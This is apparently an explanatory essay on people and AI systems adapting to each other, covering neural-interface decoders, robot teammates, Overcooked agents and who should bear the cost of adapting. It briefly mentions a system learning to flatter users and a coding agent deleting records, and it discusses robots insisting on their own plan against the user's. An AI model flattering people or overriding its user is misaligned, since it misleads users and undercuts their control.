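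Fourteen volunteers, with an average age of 23 and no known motor disorders, each wore 64 electrodes on one forearm. In five-minute trials, they used their muscles to make a cursor follow a target along an unpredictable path. The decoder began each trial with random weights and updated them about every 18 seconds. At each update, it calculated which weights would have given the lowest loss over the previous 20 seconds, then moved part of the way towards them.

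The researchers varied three settings. The decoder moved either a quarter of the way (slow) or three quarters of the way (fast) towards the best weights. Its effort penalty was either low or ten times higher, and its starting weights were either all positive or all negative. Each volunteer tried all eight combinations twice.

| Change in the decoder | Effect on tracking | Estimated effect on the user |
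|---|---|---|
| Fast instead of slow learning | Improved less during the trial | Encoder changed less |
| High instead of low effort penalty | No significant difference | More effort |
| Different starting weights | No significant difference | Slightly different encoder in some conditions |

A higher penalty made the decoder's weights smaller, and users' effort rose, as the model predicted. But users didn't fully make up for the smaller weights, so the cursor moved more slowly. With the lower penalty, some users relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, others kept up their effort and moved it faster, and some did a bit of both. The model has no term for how fast people like the cursor to move, so users' real goals probably differed from those in the model.

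The tracking results were a weaker test than they seem, because the researchers already had reason to expect them. In pilot experiments with three learning rates, only the fastest had made control worse, and Madduri chose the slowest and fastest for the main study. She also chose penalties that she didn't expect to affect tracking. The main experiment confirmed both patterns with more data.

The fast decoder may also have done worse for reasons other than a mismatch in learning rates. Three quarters of each new set of weights came from 20 seconds of data, so a few odd contractions could distort the weights even if the user had stopped learning. Madduri also suggests that random changes in muscle activity affected the slow decoder less. The researchers didn't know how fast each volunteer learned, so they couldn't check whether people did best with a decoder that matched their own rate.

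### Did the decoder change how people learned?

Burden told Gillam that "we're making devices that adapt to you". But the abstract of the researchers' preprint, *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues), states that the study revealed how an interface's properties can shape what users do. *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, by the telecoms company Orange, reports that a decoder that recalibrates too quickly hinders the user's own learning.

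There is good evidence that the users learned. They tracked the target better in the second half of the session than in the first, although the decoder's settings were the same and its weights started from scratch in every trial. The decoder therefore couldn't have carried any improvement over from one trial to the next.

It is harder to show how the decoder's settings affected what users learned, because researchers can read the decoder's weights directly but have to estimate the encoder. For each 20-second window, Madduri fitted a linear formula that predicted muscle activity from the target's position and speed and the cursor's errors. The fit was useful but incomplete. When she used it to reconstruct the cursor's movement, the average *R*² was 0.72 for position and 0.75 for velocity, where 1 would be a perfect match.

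*On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) argues that such estimates can't uniquely identify how the user adapted, and proves that two different users can produce the same estimate. For example, one user might always respond to an error with a signal of the same size, while another responds with 0.8 times the error for the first ten seconds and 1.2 times for the next ten. If the two face similar errors throughout, the formula gives 1 for both, although only the second user changed.

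Waggoner also argues that the estimate can change even if the user doesn't. Suppose a user matches the size of her signal to the error up to 2 centimetres and never contracts harder than that. Early in the trial, when errors are 4 centimetres, her signal is 2 and the estimate is 0.5. After the decoder improves and errors fall to 2 centimetres, her signal is still 2, but the estimate is now 1. Errors stayed larger with the fast decoder, so the estimate might have changed less even if users had learned just as much.

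The size of this second problem depends on how wrong the linear formula is. If people's responses were proportional to the quantities in the formula, apart from independent noise, fitting it would give the right answer on average whatever errors they faced. The formula fits imperfectly, so the problem could be present, but Waggoner doesn't reanalyse the data to measure it. The objection weakens the claim that a fast decoder made users learn less and gives some reason to doubt the estimates of their effort, but it doesn't undermine the finding that they improved between the two halves of the session.

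Waggoner proposes making small random changes to the decoder so that researchers can see how users respond to changes that weren't caused by their own behaviour or by the decoder's learning. Longer experiments that don't keep resetting the decoder would also help separate brief reactions from lasting ones.

*X2T* (2022) describes an adaptive typing interface. The researchers trained and tested it on signals people had produced while using a default interface, and compared the results with those from signals people had produced while using X2T. It did worse with the signals meant for the default interface, which suggests that people had adapted their input to X2T. However, the two interfaces may also have put people in different situations as they typed, which could explain some of the difference.

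### When adaptation isn't enough

If two intentions, such as moving left and moving right, produce the same readings, a decoder can't tell them apart, however its weights are adjusted. Madduri cites a 2016 study by Acqualagna and colleagues in which 168 beginners used a brain-computer interface with electrodes on the scalp. Even with an adaptive decoder, 22 per cent of them could not control it efficiently. They may have been unable to vary the brain signals that the decoder used. If so, using a different kind of signal might help them more than a decoder that learns faster.

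Artificial arms and hands are a harder test, because people have to find them worth wearing every day. Madduri cites 2022 research by Salminger and colleagues that found over 40 per cent of users abandon upper-limb prostheses, partly because the devices are hard to use. This suggests that many people won't put up with a long period of poor control while they and the decoder learn, although the figure doesn't measure how often co-adaptation fails, since people also give up prostheses for other reasons. It is also a reason to be cautious about results from young volunteers with no motor disorders, who had to use the interface for only a single session.

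### Sharing control with an AI copilot

Instead of trying to decode every movement more accurately, designers can have an AI system predict what the user is trying to do and help her do it. UCLA's *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (2025) applies this approach, known as shared control, to brain-computer interfaces. A simple way to share control is to blend two commands:

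movement = (1 − *w*) × decoded command + *w* × copilot's command,

where *w* is the copilot's share of control.

Suppose a woman wants a robotic arm to pick up the cup on her left, and her decoded command is −1, which means left. If the copilot predicts the left cup, both commands are −1 and the arm moves left at full speed. If it predicts the right cup, its command is +1. When the copilot's weight *w* is 0.3, the arm still moves left, at −0.4, so she can overrule the copilot. When *w* is 0.7, the arm moves right, at +0.4, however clearly she signals left. A copilot can help most when her signals are unclear, but it then has the least evidence of what she wants. Designers could let *w* rise as the copilot becomes more confident, much as Horvitz's scheduling program acted only when its confidence was high enough.

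A copilot can also affect how the user learns. Suppose it removes half of every error before she sees it, and she corrects 40 per cent of what remains. She then corrects only 20 per cent of the error her own signals would have caused, so *a* falls from 0.4 to 0.2. She performs better with the copilot but takes longer to learn to manage without it. Similarly, the pupils who used GPT Base did better in practice and worse in the exam.

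Designers could reduce the copilot's share of control as the user improves, and occasionally turn the copilot off to see what she can do alone. That makes sense if she could eventually control the arm by herself. If her signals never become clear enough, learning to manage without the copilot may not be a realistic goal, and it matters more that she can stop the arm when the copilot guesses wrong.

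## How do people, robots and software agents learn to work as a team?

The copilot for a robotic arm tries to do what its user wants. But when a person and a robot share a job, the person may prefer a plan that works badly for the robot. Suppose the two are carrying a table out of a room. The robot's sensor points forwards, so the job goes better if the robot faces the door. Its partner doesn't know this and starts turning the table the other way. The robot can give way and leave the room backwards, or it can keep turning the table its own way until she follows. Giving way leaves them with the worse plan, but insisting takes time and may make her trust the robot less.

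### When a robot should give way

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) bases the robot's choice on a simple model of the person, called the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model. It assumes that the person follows one plan at a time and reacts only to the last few moves. The person's adaptability, α, is the probability that they switch to the robot's plan after a disagreement, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

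In a simplified example, suppose the robot's plan is worth 3 points more than hers and each disagreement subtracts 1 point. If α is 0.5, she switches after 2 disagreements on average, so insisting gains 3 − 2 = 1 point. If α is 0.25, she switches after 4 on average, so insisting loses 1 point.

The robot has to estimate a new partner's α from what she does. The researchers' robot used five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five are equally likely at first, the average is 0.5. Each time she refuses to switch, the lower values become more likely.

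| What she has done | Average estimate of α | Value of insisting once more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 |
| Refused once | 0.25 | 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 |
| Refused twice | 0.17 | 0.17 × 3 − 1 = −0.50 |

With these numbers, the robot should insist once and give way if she refuses. The real system gave less weight to later rewards instead of using a fixed penalty for a disagreement, so every delay made insisting less attractive.

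The robot also has to remember enough moves to interpret the person's behaviour. In a pilot with 30 people, it looked back only one move, and in 23 per cent of cases the person and the robot kept switching to each other's plan at the same moment. When the person went back to her own plan, the robot wrongly inferred that she was copying its previous move. The researchers then had it look back three moves, which let it recognise that she was returning to her original plan.

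### Carrying a table with a robot

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa tested the model in an online experiment. Participants clicked buttons to turn a table, and videos showed a robot called HERB turning it with them. If the participant and the robot chose different directions, the table didn't move. The researchers started the table at a slight angle so that the worse plan looked closer, and kept only people who preferred that plan. The remaining 69 participants each worked with one of three versions of the robot.

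| Version of the robot | What it did | People who ended up using the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always insisted | All, since they couldn't finish otherwise |
| Mutually adaptive | Insisted until the person seemed unwilling to switch | 57% |
| Cross-trained | Swapped roles with the person to learn her preference | 26% |

People who worked with the adaptive version of HERB agreed more strongly that the robot was trustworthy than people who worked with the fixed version, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). The two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly. A fifth of the people who worked with the fixed version criticised its behaviour, for example by calling it poorly designed. The adaptive version's ratings for trustworthiness and collaboration were no more than half a point worse on a five-point scale than those of the version that learned people's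 preferences.

The adaptive robot therefore got more people to use the better plan without a clear loss of trust. But the researchers had decided in advance which plan was better, and the participants didn't carry a real table. The experiment doesn't show how much time the better plan would save, or how people would react to a heavy machine pushing against them.

Later experiments showed a drawback to having the robot give way. When 43 people repeated the task, those who had refused to switch trusted the robot more after it gave way, but only 13 per cent of them switched the next time. Another 58 people carried the table and then had to get past the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own plan for the table, 79 per cent did so again in the hallway. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

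When the robot gave way, people may have learned that they didn't need to adapt. Some people may also be more stubborn than others, which would produce the same pattern. Behaviour in the table task only weakly predicted behaviour in the hallway task, and half of those who had switched in the table task refused to switch in the hallway. Some of those who refused thought they were already on the correct side.

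### Learning from what a robot can't do

In the table-carrying model, a person who switches adopts the robot's whole plan, but people often learn only about the part they have just seen. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models this partial adaptation in a task where a person and a robot clear a table.

The person puts cups in a blue bin while the robot moves two bottles to a red one. The robot may knock the blue bin off the table when it reaches for the nearer bottle, and it can't lift the farther bottle if it's full of water. The person doesn't know either of these things at first. The table shows how many objects end up in the bins.

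| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | She also moves the bin | She also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, the person has a 90 per cent chance after each failure of learning the best response to what the robot just did. If the robot drops the blue bin while reaching for the nearer bottle, she learns to move the bin. She can learn that the farther bottle is too heavy only if the robot tries to lift it.

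Over three rounds, trying both bottles every time should clear 7.56 objects on average, even though the first attempt fails completely. Picking up only the nearer bottle should clear 6.78, and doing nothing clears 6. Over two rounds, failing on purpose should clear only 3.6 objects, compared with 4 if the robot does nothing. The robot therefore has to consider how long the team will work together before it uses a round to show what it can't do.

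In an experiment with 60 people, the researchers compared this robot with one that assumed people would learn everything from any failure. The second robot started with the nearer bottle and then tried both. Over the three rounds, teams with the first robot cleared 42 per cent more than teams with the second. The difference was 52 per cent when an experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and told the robot whether they had learned. With the second robot, six of the ten people in one group still didn't empty the bottle in the second round, because they had no reason to think it was too heavy.

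This is good evidence that people don't generalise from one failure as widely as the second robot assumed, but weaker evidence that robots should fail on purpose. No version of the experiment tested telling people at the start that the robot can't lift a full bottle, as onboarding would. The experimenter also explained the robot's error message, and people might have learned more slowly without that help. In simulations, the advantage shrank when the team worked together for many rounds, since people eventually learned everything anyway.

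### Why agents that train with themselves fail with people

A software agent can learn a game through self-play, by playing many times with copies of itself. This has worked very well in competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why it works less well in cooperative games. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can't hurt an agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent. In one of the paper's examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent may choose a plan that earns 8 points if its partner plays perfectly but only 1 if the partner doesn't.

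Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simple version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it in a dish, and both earn the same points for each soup. In one kitchen, self-play agents learned to use only the top pot. Human players used both, so an agent would wait by the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

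The researchers also recorded people playing together and trained a program to imitate them by predicting what a person would do in each situation. Another agent then learned to cook with this program as its partner. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation program scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

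The difference was smaller with real people than with a simulated player. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated player couldn't do. A team's score therefore may not show how much of the adapting the person did. The imitation program may also have helped because it behaved more erratically, which would have prepared the agent for more situations whether or not the program played like a person. The researchers suggested exploring this by training one agent in many different kitchens.

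Much of the later research instead trained agents with a wider range of partners, but this helps only if the partners' behavior includes what people want to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners made only onion soup, because tomato soup took more moves. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled it. People may have good reasons to prefer a slower plan, but a score based on delivered soups doesn't account for them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner.

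### What newer agents can do

An agent may still fail when both the partner and the kitchen are new. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent for both:

1. They trained a group of partners through self-play in thousands of computer-generated kitchens. They kept copies from early, middle and late in training, so that some partners were more skilled than others.
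2. They trained a new agent to cook with all these partners in many kitchens.
3. During this training, the new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. To predict this well, it had to anticipate its partner's next move.

Seventy-three people played in two kitchens with the new agent and five others. They scored highest with the new agent, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in those kitchens. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. These results partly support Carroll and colleagues' idea about training in many kitchens, but this wasn't enough by itself. In a simpler game where two players had to meet, an agent that had trained in many settings but only with itself scored about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the setting were new.

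An agent can also work out its partner's strategy as they play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested such an agent in an experiment with 119 people, and teams scored higher with it than with either of two other agents. Participants also trusted it more than one of the two and thought they worked together more smoothly.

AI agents still work less well with people than with other agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games with several types of agent, and these teams generally scored lower than teams of agents. The paper attributes this to differences in people's experience with Overcooked. Such short games also give people little time to learn an agent's habits.

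*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) followed players over several rounds of Overcooked. Pairs of people improved as they worked out a shared strategy. Scores for people with an AI partner stayed flat, even though these teams settled into a division of labour in which the person tended to deliver the soups and leave more of the cooking to the agent.

### Training people and robots by swapping roles

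In human teams, cross-training means learning a colleague's job as well as your own. Nikolaidis and Shah, in *Human-robot cross-training* (2013), adapted this for a person and a robot. Suppose one places screws in a board and the other drills them in. The training goes like this:

1. The person places the screws and the robot drills, using its current plan.
2. They swap. The person now drills, and the robot uses what she does to update its estimate of how she wants the drilling done.
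3. The robot works out a new plan, and they repeat the process until they agree on who does what, and when.

In cross-training, a person and a robot swap jobs, so the person learns what the robot's job involves and the robot sees how she would do it. This may be easier for her than judging each of the robot's actions, because she can show it, for example, that she likes to place all the screws before anyone drills. In an experiment with 36 people, Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with standard reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards for its actions. The teams that cross-trained performed better, and their human members trusted the robot more and rated its performance more highly. When they later worked with an actual robot, the people who had cross-trained spent less time idle and more time moving at the same time as the robot.

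These results favour cross-training over one way of teaching a robot, but they don't show whether it is better than giving the person the same amount of ordinary practice or telling her what the robot is about to do. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the research, also suggests checking whether the robot's model of the task is stabilising, to detect human errors during training.

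Cross-training works less well when a person prefers a bad plan, because the robot learns that plan from her. This is why the cross-trained version of HERB led fewer people to the better way of carrying the table than the adaptive version did. The researchers suggest combining the two methods, so that a robot could learn what a person wants and still guide her towards a better plan. The robot would have to distinguish a preference that matters to her, such as wanting tomato soup, from one based on a mistake about what the robot can see.

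### Preparing a team for the unexpected

Swapping roles becomes harder in a larger human-autonomy team, where people and autonomous agents have separate roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Suppose one person flies a drone, another takes photographs, and a software agent plans the route. The photographer may need the drone to fly lower, but the pilot can't descend until the agent has reported the height limit. Even if all three are good at their own jobs, the team can miss the photograph because the height limit arrived late.

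In coordination training, this team would practise giving each member the information they need when they need it. The training could also include failures, such as the agent sending the wrong height limit or no message at all. If the team practises only with a reliable agent, the pilot may learn to wait for its message and have no plan if none comes.

One method of this kind is perturbation training, in which a team practises with deliberate changes to the task so that it can cope with new ones later. Kumar and colleagues include a 48-person experiment from 2017 by Ramya Ramakrishnan and colleagues. It tested a learning model that let a person and a robot develop joint strategies for tasks they hadn't practised. A fair test of such training needs failures the team hasn't rehearsed, since people who do well on a familiar fault might only be remembering the drill.

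Agents need the same kind of test. Zhang and colleagues tested their agent with new partners and in new kitchens, but the basic task was the same in every kitchen. An agent that can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen may still have no useful response if its partner stops moving or the delivery counter disappears.

### Teams with language-model agents

Language models can take part in a team's conversation, so people can give them roles that don't require a robot or a game. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), researchers randomly paired people with either another person or an AI agent to make marketing campaigns, which makes it possible to compare how the two kinds of team divide the work. But most such studies cover a single session. According to *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a review by Prieto and colleagues of 62 studies of people learning with AI found mostly one-off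 experiments.

Nixon and colleagues followed 17 teams of university students over five weeks. Each team had a weekly online discussion of about ten minutes with an AI agent called Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Separate software monitored the conversation, prompted the agent to speak in certain situations without waiting for a question, and kept it to about 30 per cent of the messages. The researchers randomly gave nine teams a "cognitive" version that challenged the group when members agreed too quickly. The other eight had a "supportive" version that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions that others had ignored.

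From the first session, the students used more social language with the supportive agent. Their ratings of how helpful the agent was changed from week to week with what it did, and depended little on how much they had trusted AI beforehand. Their views of their own team changed more slowly. At first, teams with the supportive agent reported working together less well than the other teams did, so a study of only the first session would have favoured the cognitive agent. By the end, the teams with the supportive agent reported working together better than the others.

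The evidence for this reversal is limited. It comes from students' answers to three questions about how their team combined and built on ideas, and those answers didn't agree closely with each other. There were few teams, and the researchers left two sessions out of the main analysis because of technical problems and a different task. Every team had an agent, so the study can't show that either of the two versions was better than having no agent. The agent didn't remember individual students between sessions, so any lasting adaptation came from the students.

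People and AI agents have more reason to work together if each has information the other lacks. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, tested this with 69 people in a naming game. The person and the agent each saw only some features of an object and took turns proposing a name for it. The agent could accept a name or keep its own. It decided by comparing how well each name fitted the category in which it had placed the object:

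chance of accepting = fit of the proposed name / fit of the current name, up to a maximum of 1.

If the current name had a fit of 0.6 and the new one 0.3, the agent would accept the new one half the time. The names it settled on matched the combined information better than those of an agent that rejected every proposal and learned only from what it saw. But its results did not differ significantly from those of an agent that accepted every name. The experiment therefore supports exchanging information but doesn't show that the agent needs such a careful rule for accepting names.

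### Is "teammate" the right word?

Ben Shneiderman, who tested self-rearranging menus in the 1980s, objects to calling AI systems teammates. According to Tong, he wants designers to think of AI as a "supertool" and to stop portraying it as an intelligent, autonomous partner. One argument is that an AI agent described as a teammate may seem to share the blame when something goes wrong, although it can't answer for its decisions. Another is that the word "teammate" encourages designers to copy human conversation when they could give people better controls. Shneiderman argues that designers should aim for both high automation and high human control. A digital camera, for example, automates focusing and light measurement but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

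Researchers who study human-autonomy teams can reply that "teammate" describes how people and agents divide the work, and that an agent can be one without feelings, rights or a human personality. In the drone example, the software agent has its own role, and the pilot has to coordinate with it whatever anyone calls it. Designers who think of the agent as a tool may ask only whether it plans good routes, when the team also needs it to send the height limit at the right time.

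But depending on each other isn't enough to separate teammates from tools. A cyclist depends on her brakes, and the brakes do nothing unless she pulls them. The case for calling an agent a teammate is stronger when it chooses between actions and has to take into account what its partner will do, as HERB did with the table. Many chatbots don't meet that condition. Nixon and colleagues cite the argument that much of what people call collaboration with AI is consultation, delegation or instruction.

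Their own results also give Shneiderman's objection some support. Students with the supportive agent called it a teammate more often than students with the cognitive agent did, but they rated it less helpful. The word "teammate" may reflect how friendly an agent seems more than how much it contributes, and a company could encourage people to call a weak product a teammate by making it sound warm.

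Responsibility is partly separate from an agent's role, because designers can give an agent its own role without giving it the final decision. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), people and AI agents made advertisements together in a shared workspace. The agent could edit the text and images while its human partner watched and made her own changes, but only the person could submit the advertisement. This makes clear who approved the advertisement, but she can properly answer for it only if she has time to check the agent's changes.

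## When is it fair to ask people to adapt?

In the advertising experiment, only the person could submit the finished work, so she had to check whatever the agent had changed. Designers make choices like this for every AI system, and each choice affects how much people have to learn, notice and correct. Whether it is fair to ask this of people depends on what the designers could have done instead and on who suffers when people fail.

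### Reasons to ask

Nearly every useful tool takes some learning. People spend months learning to drive, and a violin isn't defective just because beginners play it badly. If designers required no learning, they would have to leave out anything a newcomer couldn't master on the first day. The forearm experiment showed that even when a device adapts to its user, the user still has to do some of the learning.

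Designers also can't remove every limit. A chatbot can't give the school coach's departure time unless it has access to that information, and no decoder can distinguish two intentions that produce the same signals. Any system that makes predictions will get some wrong, and someone has to recognise those errors.

People who learn how a system behaves also keep more control over it. A player who knows that Marvin fails on small circles can override it there and accept its advice elsewhere. If users learn nothing, the system has to guess more on their behalf, and a system that learns from people's approval may learn to flatter them.

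### How a defect becomes the user's failing

A company with a bad product can give all the same reasons for asking people to adapt. Donald Norman, who had watched people press the clear button on their calculators too often, argued in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988) that people who struggle with a device tend to blame themselves when the fault is often in the design. If a door has a pull handle but opens only when pushed, every visitor has to read a "push" sign to make up for the designer's mistake. When many people make the same error, the designer could have predicted it.

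Safety engineers follow a related rule, the hierarchy of controls. An employer should first try to remove a hazard, then replace it with something less dangerous, then put a barrier between it and the workers. Training and written procedures come next, and protective equipment such as gloves comes last.

Suppose a trained worker remembers to switch off a saw before clearing it 99.9 per cent of the time. If she clears it 20 times a day for 250 days, she will forget about five times a year. A switch that cuts the power whenever the cover opens works even when she forgets. She still needs training, but it doesn't excuse her employer from fitting the switch. Similarly, a company that worries about a coding agent deleting customer records should withhold the permission to delete before it tells programmers to read every command.

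People who are asked to supervise a system can also end up taking the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

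One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the pilots had to fly without the usual automatic protections. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer classified its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

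Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover still goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be counted as having failed.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and Elish doesn't deny it. Operators don't always get the blame, either. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers reported a computer error and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests the operators escaped blame partly because they had no way to see the malfunction, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. These few well-known accidents illustrate an idea, but they can't show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere.

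### Five tests of a fair request

Five questions can help to separate a reasonable request from an excuse. The table applies them to three cases.

| | Learning to use a prosthetic hand | Changing one's accent for speech software | Rewriting prompts after a chatbot update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from the effort? | Mainly the wearer | The speaker, and a company that avoids the cost of a fix | The company, and users who prefer the new model |
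| Who could fix the problem most cheaply? | Often neither side alone | Usually the company, if many people have the problem | The company for common faults, users for unusual prompts |
| Do people know, and can they refuse? | Usually, though refusing may mean having no working hand | Yes at home, but perhaps not on a phone line they have to use | They may get no warning and have no way to keep the old model |
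| Does the burden fall equally? | No, but the device exists for people who need it | No, some groups have to adjust far more | No, it falls on those who had learned the old model best |
| Does the learning keep its value? | Yes, while the wearer keeps a similar device | Hardly at all | Perhaps only until the next update |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The same reasoning works for everyday faults. Suppose an update makes a program misread dates, and each affected user spends six minutes correcting them. If 100,000 users are affected, they lose 10,000 hours in total, and a company that could fix the fault in 100 hours should do so. If only 50 are affected, they lose five hours, and it takes less time for them to correct the dates themselves than for the company to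 fix the fault.

That arithmetic can be unfair to small groups. Suppose speech software misunderstands a dialect, so that each speaker will lose ten hours to repetition and careful pronunciation, and a fix would take 5,000 hours. With 10,000 speakers, the fix is clearly worthwhile. With 300, the speakers lose only 3,000 hours in total, so less time is lost overall if they keep changing how they talk. But each of them still loses ten hours, just as each speaker in the larger group would. If equality matters, a company should sometimes make a fix that takes more time than it saves, especially for people who have already done more of the adjusting, as many Black users of speech recognition have.

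Letting people refuse to adapt can also work against their own interests. Pupils may want the answer from an AI tutor that gives only hints, and they may have no say in how it teaches. But the practice is for their sake, and any mathematics they learn will still be useful after the software is gone. An office worker whose boss tells her to learn the quirks of one chatbot has more reason to object, because much of the benefit goes to her employer and an update may soon make the knowledge useless. The employer could make the request fairer by giving her paid time to learn.

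There is no formula for ranking the five questions. When a mistake could injure someone, it seems reasonable to give the most weight to the question of who can best prevent it. The user's choice should count for more when a mistake would only waste her own time.

### Why a satisfied user doesn't settle it

People often stop wanting what they can't have, so asking users whether they mind may not settle these questions for a company. The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox, who doesn't choose to change his mind, from someone who deliberately learns to want less.

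Suppose a woman's phone never recognises her relatives' names, so she stops making calls by voice. A year later she tells a survey that she is happy with the phone and has no use for voice calls. She is sincere, but the fault helped produce her answer. One way to check is to fix the fault and see what she does. If she starts calling people by voice, she had been indifferent partly because the feature didn't work for her. If she still prefers to type, she may simply have found that typing suits her.

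Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is about more serious deprivation. Khader defines adaptive preferences as those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed under bad conditions, and that they would probably give up under better ones. Getting used to an awkward menu wouldn't fit this definition, but giving up on an artificial arm, along with work that a better one would have made possible, might. Khader also warns against assuming that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. They may be making the best of poor options, so designers should ask them about better ones before deciding what they need.

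Complaints alone don't show whether it is fair to ask people to adapt. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them from accepting wrong advice.

### A driver, a car and a jury

Drivers of partly automated cars have an especially difficult job, because they have to keep watching the system even though they rarely have to intervene. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

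The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes the many warnings McGee's car had given him. Each time a driver switched on the steering feature, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual said the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, though the two sides disputed whether McGee had read it. He testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs.

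The design let McGee use Autopilot on the two-lane country road where he crashed, despite the manual. A driver who ignored too many warnings to pay attention got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but he could get it back by shifting into park and then into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on his last drive. He had adapted to the system by learning how to get round its safeguard. Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

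McGee's beliefs about the car are less clear. He testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked vehicle, but also that he knew it couldn't stop in every situation. Tesla had claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, though he thought he had probably watched videos about the car's features.

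In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and assigned most of the fault to McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of about $243 million. The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him.

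In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the accident. It also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. But one of them thought a longer wait after a strikeout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla called this speculation.

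The answer to Calabresi's question depends on which period before the crash one considers. In the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash, as the court order records. In the three months before that, Tesla was better placed to see a pattern of strikeouts and to make Autopilot harder to switch back on. That is one way to justify dividing the fault, though the jury may have reasoned differently. The two people beside the Tahoe had not accepted any of the risks that McGee may have known about and accepted.

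McGee isn't a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because he had a clear view of the junction and could have braked. Elish's example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits the idea better. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver.

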